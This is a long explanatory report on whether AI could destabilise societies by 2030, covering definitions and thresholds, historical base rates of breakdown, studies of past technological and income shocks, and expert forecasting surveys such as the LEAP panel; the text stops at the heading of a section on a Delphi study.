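# Will AI destabilise societies by 2030? The forecasts, the evidence and how to judge them

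## What counts as destabilisation, and what a forecast must specify

Forecasters, economists and security researchers disagree about how much damage artificial intelligence (AI) could do in the next few years. Their expectations range from awkward adjustments in offices and schools to mass unemployment, failing power grids or war. The question here is whether AI will destabilise societies, short of human extinction, by 31 December 2030. Destabilisation means a serious loss of normal functioning, which would not have happened without AI, in an economy, essential services, public order or international peace.

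Two people can expect the same future and still disagree about whether AI will destabilise societies by 2030. Suppose both expect an AI-driven cyberattack in 2029 that costs $150 billion, and both think the country will be back to normal within months. One answers yes because they count a catastrophe as destabilisation, while the other answers no because they count only collapse.

Published surveys differ in the same way. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts answer in rounds, see one another's anonymous answers and may revise their own. Its 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of a "catastrophic" outcome within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveyed a standing panel of AI experts and practised forecasters, and the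 median expert put the chance of an AI "catastrophe" by 2030 at 1% or less. Most of that gap could come from the definitions. Saeri and colleagues define a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things like democratic norms. The Forecasting Research Institute defines it as the death of more than a tenth of humanity. The headline of an Axios article, *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), omits the definition, although the article gives it.

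Saeri and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their thresholds may not be equivalent, and the differences are probably large. At $10 million per death, a rate one prediction market uses, a million deaths would equal $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold.

### A scale with four levels

A common scale distinguishes such forecasts from one another. Levels 1 and 4 below use the thresholds in the Forecasting Research Institute's questions, and levels 2 and 3 cover the very large range between them.

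| Level | What has to happen, with AI as a cause | Past event of that size, from any cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Harm event | A single event kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage | Hurricane Harvey, 2017 |
| 2. National crisis | A major economy suffers about a year of unemployment above 10%, weeks without essential services, or sustained mass violence | The Great Depression in the United States |
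| 3. International crisis | Great powers go to war with one another, or more than one million people die | Either world war |
| 4. Global catastrophe | More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | None in the past century |

*Costliest U.S. Tropical Cyclones*, a table from NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, lists four hurricanes that each cost the United States more than $100 billion in 2024 dollars: Katrina ($200 billion), Harvey ($160 billion), Ian ($118.5 billion) and Maria ($115.2 billion). The other threshold for level 1, fifty deaths, is much easier to reach. A single airliner crash can kill that many people, and at $10 million per death, fifty deaths equal a loss of half a billion dollars.

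Even the larger sum need not destabilise a large country. Harvey, Maria and 14 other weather disasters cost the United States $306.2 billion in 2017, a record at the time, according to NOAA's *Hurricane Costs*. Unemployment kept falling, from 4.3% in the third quarter of that year to 4.0% in the first quarter of 2018, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The cost was less than 2% of the country's yearly output, which a rich economy of that size can absorb but a small one can't. Maria killed more than 2,900 people and left much of Puerto Rico without power for months, which would count as level 2 in a major economy. None of this shows in the national unemployment rate, which covers only the 50 states and the District of Columbia, according to the notes to FRED's *Unemployment Rate (UNRATE)*.

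Unemployment can wreck an economy without killing anyone directly. Between 1929 and 1933, US output fell by almost 27% and unemployment rose from 3.2% to 25.2%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2007-2009 Recession*, while thousands of banks failed. That clearly meets level 2. More recent slumps are harder to classify. In the recession of 2007 to 2009, the longest since the Second World War, output fell by 4.3% and unemployment peaked at 10% in October 2009 (Rich, *The Great Recession*), so it reached the threshold but did not stay above it. In April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, unemployment hit 14.8%, the highest rate since the series began in 1948. It then dropped by 6.4 percentage points in four months as employers recalled furloughed workers (Falk, Romero and colleagues, 2021, *Unemployment Rates During the COVID-19 Pandemic*). The peak was far higher than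 in 2009, but the spike was too short for level 2. The closest post-war American case is September 1982 to June 1983, when unemployment stayed above 10% for ten months (Rosnick, 2010, *The Adult Recession*).

Anyone who counts 2009 as destabilisation will want a lower line, and will then give higher probabilities without knowing anything more about AI. The unemployment rate also leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, so it could stay under 10% if AI displaced millions of workers and many of them gave up. The labour force participation rate, the share of adults who are working or looking for work, would show the loss. US unemployment stood between 4.1% and 4.3% through the spring and summer of 2026, according to Equibles' *Unemployment Rate (UNRATE)*, a copy of the official series. To reach level 2, it would have to rise about six points, compared with five in the Great Recession,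 and then stay there.

Common estimates put deaths at 15 to 20 million in the First World War and 60 to 80 million in the Second, which killed roughly 3% of the people then alive. Both wars are far above the threshold for level 3 and well below the threshold for level 4, which today would mean more than 800 million deaths. A forecaster can therefore think that a terrible war is quite possible but that a global catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

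### The routes

Six routes to serious harm come up again and again in the literature:

- **Job loss:** employers replace workers with AI faster than other work can absorb them.
- **Financial crash:** investors lose confidence in AI companies, or automated trading and lending go wrong together, and credit dries up.
- **Failure of infrastructure:** attackers armed with AI, or errors by AI systems themselves, shut down power, water, payments or hospitals.
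- **Misuse of biology:** AI helps someone make and release a pathogen who could not have done it alone.
- **Political breakdown:** propaganda, surveillance and concentrated power wear away elections and public trust until a government loses control or takes all of it.
- **War:** AI speeds up military decisions beyond what leaders can check, or one state attacks to stop a rival from gaining a decisive lead.

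The first two could cause a national crisis without any deaths. Biology and war are the most direct routes to levels 3 and 4. For level 1, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel most often expected either AI errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks, followed by military systems.

### Turning a claim into a question

A forecast can be checked only if it states the event, the deadline, what counts as caused by AI, and the resolution criterion, which is the written rule for deciding whether the event has happened. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will AI cause a major catastrophic event that kills millions of people* (2025), a question posted for review on a public forecasting site, gave an event and a deadline ("within the next ten years"), but its only further detail was a link to a news story.

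A reader can't tell whether the millions must die in one event or may die in many, or what share of the blame AI must carry, or who decides. Moved to level 3 and to 2030, the question could read:

> Will a single war, epidemic, attack or accident kill more than one million people between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2030? The event counts only if, without AI, it would not have happened or would have killed fewer than one million. The death toll is the latest United Nations estimate available on 31 December 2031. Five judges decide by majority vote whether the event meets the condition about AI, and the organisers publish the judges' names before the question opens.

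This is clumsy and will still produce disputes, but two people betting on it would know what they were betting on. It needs the judges because no data series records causes. *Long list of AI questions*, a collection of draft forecasting questions, refers similar problems to a "resolution council".

A forecast must specify its dates and sources because the figures used to judge it can be revised or uncertain. *Statement of William W. Beach* (Beach, 2020), issued when Beach headed the statistics bureau, put the US unemployment rate for April 2020 at 14.7%; the series now shows 14.8%. Hurricane Maria cost $90 billion in the prices of its time, so it passes a $100 billion threshold only after adjustment for inflation. Fox News reported the official 95% range for Hurricane Ian's cost as $83 billion to $155 billion, so it is unclear whether Ian passed that threshold. The organisation that maintains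 the data can also change. Since July 2025, Climate Central, a non-profit research group, has maintained the disaster-cost dataset that NOAA built.

A strict rule can also produce a result that seems wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June 2026 the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two models from the AI company Anthropic. The Institute ruled that this did not count because Anthropic had already released the models, so someone who had correctly forecast government intervention in general got no credit.

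### What counts as caused by AI

The cause is the hardest of the four parts to specify. Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, a question on a play-money prediction market, has unusually detailed rules. The damage must come from a single event, follow directly from what an AI system decided, did or produced, and be damage that would not have happened without AI. Ordinary software bugs do not count. A disaster counts if a person told an AI to cause it and left the planning to the AI, but not if the AI served only as a research assistant. When asked about terrorists who build a bomb with a chatbot's help, the question's creator said this would count if the bomb was a new, much more powerful type, but not if they could have built it from a manual.

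The definition of destabilisation used here is wider and includes human misuse, as long as the damage would not have happened without AI. Saeri and colleagues also include the deliberate use of AI as a weapon. If a terrorist started an epidemic after months of advice from a chatbot, it would count in their study but quite possibly not on Manifold.

The test of "would it have happened without AI?" works tolerably for a crash or an attack but badly for an economy. If US unemployment averages 11% in 2029 and would have averaged 9.5% without AI, then AI has pushed it past the 10% line but accounts for only a small part of it. Economists would also disagree about the 9.5%, because it can only be estimated, not observed. If shares in AI companies collapse and cause banks to fail, the collapse counts as caused by AI, since there would have been no boom without it, even if no AI system malfunctioned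 or took anyone's job. Manifold's rules exclude most market swings for roughly this reason.

*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) explores how disinformation, concentrated wealth and other AI harms could interact until together they amount to a catastrophe, though none would have done so alone. Bales argues that this is plausible enough to take seriously, not that it is inevitable. On such a path there may be no single event to judge. The Forecasting Research Institute's respondents disagreed about whether AI can be separated from other causes of catastrophe. Some thought AI so entangled with every path to catastrophe that they found it hard to imagine one without it, while others treated the main non-AI dangers as risks in their own right. The first group has a point about the future, but once AI is part of every hospital, bank and army, almost any disaster will count as "caused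 by AI" under a loose causal test, and we will learn very little from that label.

### Forecasts, conditional forecasts and scenarios

A forecast gives a probability to an event, with a rule for deciding whether the event happened. A forecast of 10% means the event is unlikely but possible, and one decade without the event does not refute the forecast.

A conditional forecast gives a probability on the assumption that something else happens first. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about level 4 in two imagined worlds, one where AI stays a capable assistant and one where by 2030 it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert's figures for 2030 were 0.08% in the slow world and 1% in the rapid one. Neither is an overall forecast. If those were the only two possible worlds, the overall probability would be

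P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if rapid) × P(rapid) + P(catastrophe if slow) × P(slow).

If the chance of rapid progress is one in four, a figure chosen only for illustration, the overall risk is 0.25 × 1% + 0.75 × 0.08%, or about 0.3%. A newspaper that printed the 1% without its condition would overstate the risk about threefold.

A forecast's conditions are easy to overlook. The Delphi result assumes "business as usual". *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, MIT's website for the study, defines this as governments and companies adding no new safeguards aimed at AI. If they add some and nothing terrible happens, that will not show that the experts were wrong.

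A scenario is a coherent story of one possible future that shows how one step could lead to another. It need not include a probability. Adding detail makes the story more convincing but less likely to come true as written. If each of ten steps has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all ten happening is about 11%.

The pace of AI affects which conditional forecasts deserve most attention, and in late 2026 that pace is fast. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), over a billion people use conversational AI every week, and one study found that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. If that continued from October 2026 to the end of 2030, the length would double another seven to twelve times. Nobody knows whether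 it will continue, and the ability to complete longer software tasks does not lead directly to lay-offs or power cuts. But the report also describes an "evidence dilemma": governments need evidence before they act, and by the time they have it, it may be too late. At these rates, a statistic published a year late describes the effects of systems that are two or three doublings out of date.

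## What history shows about breakdown and technological shocks

To estimate how likely a country is to break down by 2030, a forecaster can start by ignoring AI and counting how often countries have broken down before. The base rate is the number of breakdowns divided by the number of chances for one to happen. The reference class is the set of cases counted.

### From a yearly rate to a rate by 2030

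Suppose 2% of countries break down in a typical year. A country then has a 98% chance of getting through any one year, and a 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 92.2% chance of getting through the four years from 2027 to 2030. The chance of at least one breakdown is the remainder, about 7.8%. For a yearly rate r and n years, the formula is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

Multiplying 2% by four gives 8%, which is close enough. At higher rates, multiplying overstates the risk. A 20% annual risk over four years comes to 59%, not 80%. The formula assumes that the risk is the same every year and that one year's outcome does not affect the next year's risk, which is only roughly true of wars and slumps.

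Choosing the reference class is harder than calculating the base rate. For the United States, a forecaster could count all countries since 1955, only rich democracies, or only the United States itself. A wide class includes many cases, but most are nothing like the United States. A narrower class is more similar but may contain no breakdowns, which would not mean the risk is zero. No rule settles the choice, so it makes sense to try several classes and see how much the estimates differ.

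The probability also depends on how many countries the forecast covers. A national crisis (level 2) requires only one major economy to fail. If each of ten major economies had an independent 1% risk each year, there would be a 33% chance of at least one failing within four years. Slumps spread from country to country, so failures would tend to happen together and the true figure would be lower, but still well above the 4% for a single country.

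### How often governments collapse, and where

*A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) found 141 onsets of instability in about 7,500 country-years between 1955 and 2003, or 1.9% a year. The data came from the Political Instability Task Force, a research group funded by the CIA. An onset was the start of a civil war with at least 1,000 deaths, a sudden collapse of central authority or shift towards dictatorship, or a genocide or mass killing of political opponents. Peaceful transitions to democracy did not count.

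This is not a base rate for level 2, because many of the 141 episodes were coups in small countries, some of them almost bloodless. Sub-Saharan Africa accounts for 49 of the episodes. The list includes China, India, Russia, France (for the collapse of the Fourth Republic in 1958) and the United Kingdom (for the conflict in Northern Ireland), but not the United States, Japan or Germany.

Goldstone and colleagues then looked for whatever sets the unstable countries apart. They matched each of 117 onsets with three countries from the same region that had stayed stable at the time, and compared conditions two years before the onset. Four variables were enough to sort more than 80% of the cases correctly:

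- **Type of government.** Full democracies and full autocracies were both fairly safe. The danger lay in between, above all in partial democracies with "factionalism", where polarised blocs compete for power and refuse to compromise. Their odds of instability were about 37 times those of a full autocracy.
- **Infant mortality.** A country with higher mortality than three-quarters of the world had nearly seven times the odds of one with lower mortality than three-quarters.
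- **Conflict next door.** Four or more neighbours with major armed conflicts multiplied the odds by 22.
- **State-led discrimination** against a minority roughly doubled the odds.

To test the model, they forecast each year from 1995 to 2004 using only earlier data. Of the 21 onsets in that decade, 18 happened in countries the model had placed in the top fifth for risk. Another 233 country-years in the top fifth passed without an onset, so about 93% of the alarms were false. That is normal for rare events, and the alarms were still informative, because onsets occurred in 7.2% of country-years in the top fifth and 0.3% of the rest.

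For AI, the variables that Goldstone and colleagues dropped matter more than the four they kept. They tested income, inequality, inflation, recession and public debt, and none was significant once the other four were in the model. If this finding holds, a recession caused by AI would push a stable rich democracy into civil war or dictatorship only if it first changed the country's politics.

The model may no longer hold, because its accuracy fell considerably after 2004, according to *Political Instability Prediction Model's Accuracy Declined After 2004*, a summary of a later re-test. The Arab uprisings explain only part of the decline. *Explainable models for forecasting the emergence of political instability* (Baillie, Howe and colleagues, 2021) used only three predictors: type of government, infant mortality and the number of years since the last episode. Type of government and infant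 mortality have therefore lasted better than the rest of the model. The base rate has also fallen, with 35 onsets in the decade to 1974 and 17 between 1995 and 2003.

### Deep slumps and wars between great powers

Deep slumps and great-power wars are too rare for a model of this kind, so this report relies on rough counts. Since 1929 the United States has had one slump that clearly meets the unemployment test for level 2, the Great Depression, and one that nearly does, in 1982 and 1983. One case in 97 years is about 1% a year, and two are about 2%. Both figures are probably too high, because the count starts in the year the Depression began. The 10% unemployment threshold also fits some countries badly. Spain's unemployment stayed above it from late 2008 into the 2020s, and the Spanish state kept functioning.

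The annual rate of wars between great powers depends almost entirely on the starting date. Between 1815 and 1945 there were seven, or 5.3% a year: the Crimean War, France against Austria in 1859, Prussia against Austria in 1866, France against Prussia in 1870, Russia against Japan in 1904 (if Japan already counted as a great power) and the two world wars. Since 1945 there have been none, unless one counts the fighting between American and Chinese troops in Korea.

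We can estimate the risk of war even from a record that contains no wars. Laplace's rule of succession does this by adding two imaginary years to the record, one with a war and one without. After eighty peaceful years, the estimated risk of a war is 1 in 82 for the next year and 4 in 85 at some point in the next four years.

| Event | Record | Yearly rate | Chance in four years |
|---|---|---|---|
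| Onset of political instability, average country | 141 in about 7,500 country-years | 1.9% | 7.4% |
| The same, country in the top fifth for risk | 18 in 251 country-years | 7.2% | 26% |
| The same, all other countries | 3 in 995 country-years | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| US unemployment above 10% for about a year | 1 or 2 in 97 years | 1–2% | 4–8% |
| Great-power war, at the rate of 1815–1945 | 7 in 131 years | 5.3% | 20% |
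| Great-power war, at the rate since 1945 | 0 in 80 years | 1.2% | 4.7% |

The seven wars also differ enormously in size. All would count as level 3, but only the two world wars resemble what most people fear today.

All these rates cover breakdown from every cause, so they don't measure the chance that AI will destabilise a society. Worldwide, two or three countries a year have typically slid into instability. Eight to twelve more will probably do so by 2030 even if AI has no effect, and some people will blame AI for several of them. If AI doubled a country's annual risk from 2% to 4%, its chance of a breakdown by 2030 would rise from 7.8% to 15.1%. Even then, AI would be the deciding cause of only about half of the breakdowns in such countries.

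### What happened when people suddenly lost income

Base rates don't show how a new technology might lead to disorder. To study this, economic historians have looked for shocks that hit some places harder than others and compared those places.

The clearest case involving a machine comes from England. Before mechanisation, farm labourers earned up to half of their winter income by threshing, or beating grain out of the husk by hand. Horse-driven threshing machines made each worker about five times as productive, so farmers needed far fewer workers. In August 1830 labourers in Kent began to riot. The riots, carried out in the name of a mythical "Captain Swing", spread across 45 counties, with more than 3,000 incidents of arson, looting and machine-breaking, until the army put them down.

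*Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) compared 9,674 parishes, using advertisements in 60 regional newspapers and official farming surveys to locate the machines. The probability of a riot was 13.6% in parishes without a recorded machine and 26.1% in parishes with one.

That gap alone doesn't prove that machines caused riots. Farmers may have avoided buying machines where labourers were already angry, which would hide part of the effect, or the parishes may have differed in some other way. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes by soil type. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with heavy clay therefore had fewer machines for reasons unrelated to the labourers' mood. Before 1830 these parishes had been no calmer or angrier than others, but in 1830 they had fewer riots.

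Each recorded machine led to about 6.5 extra riots by this method, compared with fewer than 0.4 in the simple comparison. The larger number is more plausible given that most machines never appeared in print. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and only 36 of these had an advertisement mentioning one. If each recorded machine stands for about nine real ones, the effect is nearer 0.7 riots per machine, which is still large compared with the average of 0.3 riots per parish.

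In the half of parishes closer to a manufacturing town, where labourers could leave and find other work, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the remoter half. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which poor families used to keep a cow or some sheep. Caprettini and Voth treat both results as suggestive because they could not apply the soil method to the smaller samples. Machines were one of several causes of the riots, which also included a poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium.

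This shock arrived slowly. Andrew Meikle invented the threshing machine in 1786, farmers adopted it in large numbers only after 1810, and the riots came in 1830. But once winter earnings had gone, the disorder spread across most of the country within months.

Governments can also take away income by cutting spending. In *Austerity and anarchy* (2020), Ponticelli and Voth counted riots, anti-government demonstrations, general strikes, political assassinations and attempted revolutions in 24 European countries from 1919 to 2008. Countries averaged fewer than 1.4 such events in years when public spending rose, and about four in years when the government cut it by 5% of national output or more. Tax rises made almost no difference to the number of events.

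The state of the economy mattered less than the size of the spending cuts. For a country of 10 million people whose output is shrinking by 2%, Ponticelli and Voth's estimates imply 0.11 events a year if the government cuts spending by 1% of output, and 0.72 if it cuts by 10%. If output instead shrinks by 10% and the cut stays at 1%, the figure is 0.27. They also show that protests can start before anyone has lost a benefit. In France in 1995 and Italy in 1994, protests surged around the time the government presented its plan to parliament.

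To rule out a hidden crisis as the cause of both the cuts and the protests, they looked at cuts that could be predicted from what neighbouring countries had done the year before. The estimated effect was roughly ten times larger, but I trust its direction more than its size because neighbours share many other troubles.

Shocks of this kind also change how people vote. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, studied Western Europe from the late 1990s to 2016. They estimated each person's exposure to automation from the jobs that person would probably have held before robots arrived, how easily machines could do those jobs, and how fast the country was installing robots. They did not use current jobs because those may themselves be a result of automation. A person more exposed than three-quarters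 of the sample was 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than a person less exposed than three-quarters, according to the researchers' university, Bocconi. Average support for such parties in the sample was only about 5%.

The researchers told PsyPost that automation was one cause among several here too (*Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*). Stanig suspects that angry voters turned to the right partly because trade unions had declined.

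Autor, Dorn and colleagues reached a related result for trade in *Importing Political Polarization?* (2020). They compared American districts whose industries faced heavy competition from Chinese imports with districts that faced little, in elections from 2000 to 2016. The exposed districts moved to the right overall. Moderates in these districts lost ground to conservative Republicans where most residents were white, and to liberal Democrats where most belonged to minorities.

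The four studies suggest that a shock is most dangerous when it quickly removes a large share of income in places where people have few alternatives. AI could do this if it eliminated one kind of work in towns that depend on it, but the risk would be much lower if the same number of losses were spread over a decade and a whole country. Compensation probably helps, given how strongly unrest follows spending cuts, and there may be money for it. Colantone points out, in Bocconi University's account, that firms adopting robots tend to be successful and that their gains could pay for redistribution. But workers may not receive a share, just as labourers in 1830 saw little of the farmers' gains.

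None of the four shocks clearly reached level 2. Even in 1830 to 1832, 86% of English parishes had no riot, and Ponticelli and Voth's count includes demonstrations of as few as a hundred people. Historians study the Swing riots because they were exceptional, so the case can show that machines are able to cause mass unrest but not how often they do. Comparing exposed places with sheltered ones measures the difference between them, which doesn't show what happened to the country as a whole.

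These results seem to clash with the Task Force's finding that economic variables add nothing, probably because the studies looked at different outcomes. Lost income leads to riots and protest votes fairly reliably, while civil wars and coups depend more on whether political institutions hold. Protest voting could still lead to civil war or a coup if, over years, it turned a full democracy into a partial one with warring factions, but four years is a short time for that to happen.

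### Turchin's forecast for 2020

Peter Turchin, who studies history with mathematical models, thinks the connection is much tighter. In his structural-demographic theory, societies go through long cycles of stability and crisis, and three pressures build up before a crisis. Ordinary people's living standards stagnate or fall. The wealth they lose flows upwards and produces more rich and highly educated people than there are positions of power, which Turchin calls "elite overproduction". Meanwhile the state runs up debt and loses public trust. Some of those who fail to get a position then turn against the established elite and lead the discontented.

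In the formal version the three pressures multiply:

political stress = mass discontent × competition within the elite × weakness of the state.

If each doubles, stress rises eightfold, whereas a country with only one of the three problems may stay calm.

In 2010 Turchin used these trends to forecast growing instability in the United States and Western Europe over the next decade, with a peak around 2020. Ten years later he and Andrey Korotayev checked the forecast against counts of demonstrations and riots. Both had risen sharply in the United States, Britain and several other Western European countries, which the two took as support for the theory. *Using AI to model future societal instability* (Zeng, Blank and Schroeder, 2025) quotes Turchin's 2023 book *End Times*, in which he recalls that the data had pointed to a spike around 2020 and implies that it had arrived.

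Turchin deserves credit for publishing a date ten years ahead. But he set no threshold for "growing instability", and unrest could only rise or fall, so the forecast could have come true by chance. The pandemic, which his model did not forecast, also makes it hard to tell how much of the turmoil in 2020 came from his three pressures. American unrest in 2020 and 2021 stayed below level 2 on the scale used here, so a forecast of a national crisis would have failed.

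Zeng and colleagues accept that inequality causes political tension and that the rise of populist parties has been destabilising, but in their model the main pressure is ageing, which leaves fewer workers to pay taxes and more pensioners to support. They project that the working-age share of China's population will fall by about 15 percentage points between 2010 and 2050, compared with about four in the United States and two in Sweden and India. The likely result is a spending crisis in China and social tension elsewhere, rather than a breakdown of the state. They also mention research that traces Western populism to the end of the post-war boom in the 1970s and 1980s, long before Turchin's spike. Their forecast runs over decades, so it can hardly be tested by 2030 either.

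Debt and inequality, two of Turchin's central variables, did not improve the Task Force model's forecasts, which is another difficulty for his theory. But the model's emphasis on divided elites is close to his.

If Turchin is right that graduates supply the leaders of revolts, AI would be most destabilising where it blocks their careers. There is a little evidence that educated people react politically to such threats. *Technological vulnerability among the higher educated* (2025) reports that among graduates too, those who feel vulnerable to new technology have different party preferences from those who don't, which complicates the usual view that graduates are the winners from technological change. A difference in party preference is only weak evidence that these graduates would lead a revolt.

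### Does AI have a fair reference class?

Many people who expect severe disruption would reject these historical comparisons. They would say that threshing machines did one job on one kind of farm, and a labourer could walk to a town where factories were hiring. AI may become able to do factory and office jobs at the same time, and because it is software, it can spread without forty years of manufacturing and price cuts. On this view, the past is reassuring only because displaced workers could always find other work, and AI could remove that option. Caprettini and Voth give the argument some support. They note that recent technologies displaced workers gradually, affected a small part of the labour force and often created skilled jobs, and they warn that the calm of recent times is not inevitable.

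The usual reply is that every major technology looked unprecedented when it arrived. As Caprettini and Voth recall, Marx in 1867, Keynes in 1931 and Leontief in 1952 all predicted that machines would cause unemployment and, with it, political instability, yet such unrest has so far been rare. A reference class can also consist of countries rather than technologies, as the Task Force's did. Between 1955 and 2003, those countries experienced computers, industrial robots, oil shocks and the early internet while the rate of new instability fell. The Task Force's 1.9% figure therefore already reflects technological shocks of ordinary size.

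New technology sometimes makes a base rate unreliable, which weakens this reply. Someone in 1945 who relied on the previous 131 years would have expected about four more great-power wars by now. None came, and many historians partly credit nuclear weapons. AI could have the opposite effect and make breakdown more common than past rates suggest.

AI's novelty is a reason to trust the base rate less, but it doesn't show whether the risk is higher or lower, or by how much. A 40% chance of a year of mass unemployment in the United States by 2030 implies a risk of about 12% a year, six to twelve times the historical rate. That could be right, but the case for it has to rest on evidence about how AI is affecting jobs, and how fast.

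## Expert panels on catastrophic risk

Past breakdowns can't show how much AI will change the odds of the next one. To estimate this, researchers have to ask people who might know. Two large studies from 2026 did this: the Forecasting Research Institute's survey and the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, a team led from MIT and the University of Queensland. The survey's headline result was a chance of 1% or less, while the Delphi study's was 18 risks above 10%. These results rest on different definitions of catastrophe, and the two teams also chose different kinds of experts, worded their questions differently and combined the answers in different ways.

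### What the LEAP panel expects

The Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) answers new questions about AI roughly every month, and the Institute plans to score the answers as events unfold. The panel's 339 experts (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025) were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists (Forecasting Research Institute, *Introducing LEAP*). The same questions go to 60 superforecasters, who have a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts, and to about 1,400 members of the American public.

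Wave 9 of the survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and covered major risks. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely a level 1 harm event (at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage) was before the end of 2050. The median expert answered 62% and the median superforecaster 70%, while the public's figure was 35%. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens at all, will happen by 2031, and a 50% chance that it will happen by 2035.

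Multiplying the experts' two answers gives a rough forecast for the period that matters here:

62% × 25% = 15.5%, or about 16% by 2031.

The same sum gives 17.5% for the superforecasters.

These products are only approximate, because the person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. Suppose three experts give 30%, 62% and 90% for an event by 2050, and 25%, 10% and 60% for its timing. The medians are again 62% and 25%, but the experts' own products are 7.5%, 6.2% and 54%. The median of those is 7.5%, about half the product of the medians. If the same answers were paired differently, the median could be 22.5%. The deadline is also slightly later than this report's. If "by 2031" means the end of that year and the risk builds up evenly, the figure for the end of 2030 is nearer 13%. "Between 10% and 20%" is about as precise as the published medians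 allow.

For a global catastrophe (level 4), the median expert's answers in the slow and rapid worlds were:

| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

The Institute summarises this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold. I wouldn't rely much on that larger ratio, since few people can tell a risk of 0.08% from one of 0.2%, and an answer of 0.2% would have made the increase fivefold. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and the public less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective measures before anything could kill a tenth of humanity.

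Wave 9 also covered democracies becoming authoritarian. Two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, are now rated authoritarian by the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, and the median expert expects about the same number in 2040. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees a roughly 25% chance of four or more by then, and a 5% chance of five or more. Two large democracies turning authoritarian would be a political upheaval on a scale not seen since the 1930s. But the forecast runs to 2040 rather than 2030, and the Institute's summary gives no matching probability for slow progress, so we can't tell how much of the 25% comes from AI.

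The cybercrime forecasts cover a nearer date and are easier to check. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, up from $10.3 billion in 2022. The median expert expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, with a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more in the rapid case. Many respondents expected deepfakes and automated, personalised fraud to drive the increase.

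If losses kept growing as fast as they did between 2022 and 2025, they would reach about $85 billion in 2031, which is more than the median expert expects even with rapid AI progress. $70 billion is less than a quarter of what weather disasters cost the United States in 2017. Spread over a year and a great many victims, losses of that size would be a serious crime problem, but they would not destabilise a society or even count as a single level 1 event.

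### A question that respondents misread

To combine the slow and rapid figures for 2030 into one forecast, we need the probability of rapid progress. The Institute's first report on the LEAP panel mistakenly stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. The Institute later corrected that sentence, because nobody had asked the experts for that probability.

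The story of the correction comes from titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Titotal, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes three things that a survey could ask about:

- the probability that AI progress will be rapid;
- the probability that "rapid" will be the panel's most common verdict in 2030;
- the share of panellists who will choose "rapid" in 2030.

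The Institute had asked for the share of panellists, but in a footnote it described the question as if it were about the panel's verdict, and in the main text it reported the answers as the probability of rapid progress.

These can differ a lot. In titotal's example, an expert thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. If it happens, the expert is 90% sure that the panel will recognise it, and if it doesn't, there is still a 20% chance that the panel will wrongly choose "rapid". The probability of a "rapid" verdict is then

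0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 36%.

Predicting the share of panellists is also difficult because the best answer depends on the scoring rule. Suppose 90% of panellists would choose "rapid" in a rapid world and 20% in any other. A forecaster scored on squared error should give the average of the two shares, weighted by the probability of each world, which is again 36%. A forecaster scored on absolute error should give 20%, the share in the more likely world. The Institute uses squared error, but hardly anyone works out what answer that requires in the middle of a long survey, and the question ran to three and a half pages. At least one superforecaster, David Mathers, admitted that he had misread it.

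The Institute chose the odd wording so that the question could be scored. Experts may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but anyone can count votes. Ezra Karger of the Institute told titotal that the error had no large effect on the report's main findings, and titotal accepts this. Titotal suggests asking for the probability directly and adding a separate question that can be scored.

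The 23% therefore can't go into the formula that combines the slow and rapid forecasts. There was also a "moderate" scenario, for which the summary of Wave 9 gives no catastrophe figure. If the risk under moderate progress is between the other two, the panel's overall figure for a global catastrophe by 2030 is between 0.08% and 1%.

Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the error, also complains that even the slow scenario is too fast. It has household robots making coffee and loading dishwashers in some homes by 2030, whereas forecasters on the site Metaculus put the median date for a reliable household robot in mid-2032. Respondents who thought the slow scenario too fast had no slower option, and reading an ambitious baseline may have raised their other answers. AI has since advanced so fast in software that the complaint now applies mainly to the robots.

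### The Delphi study

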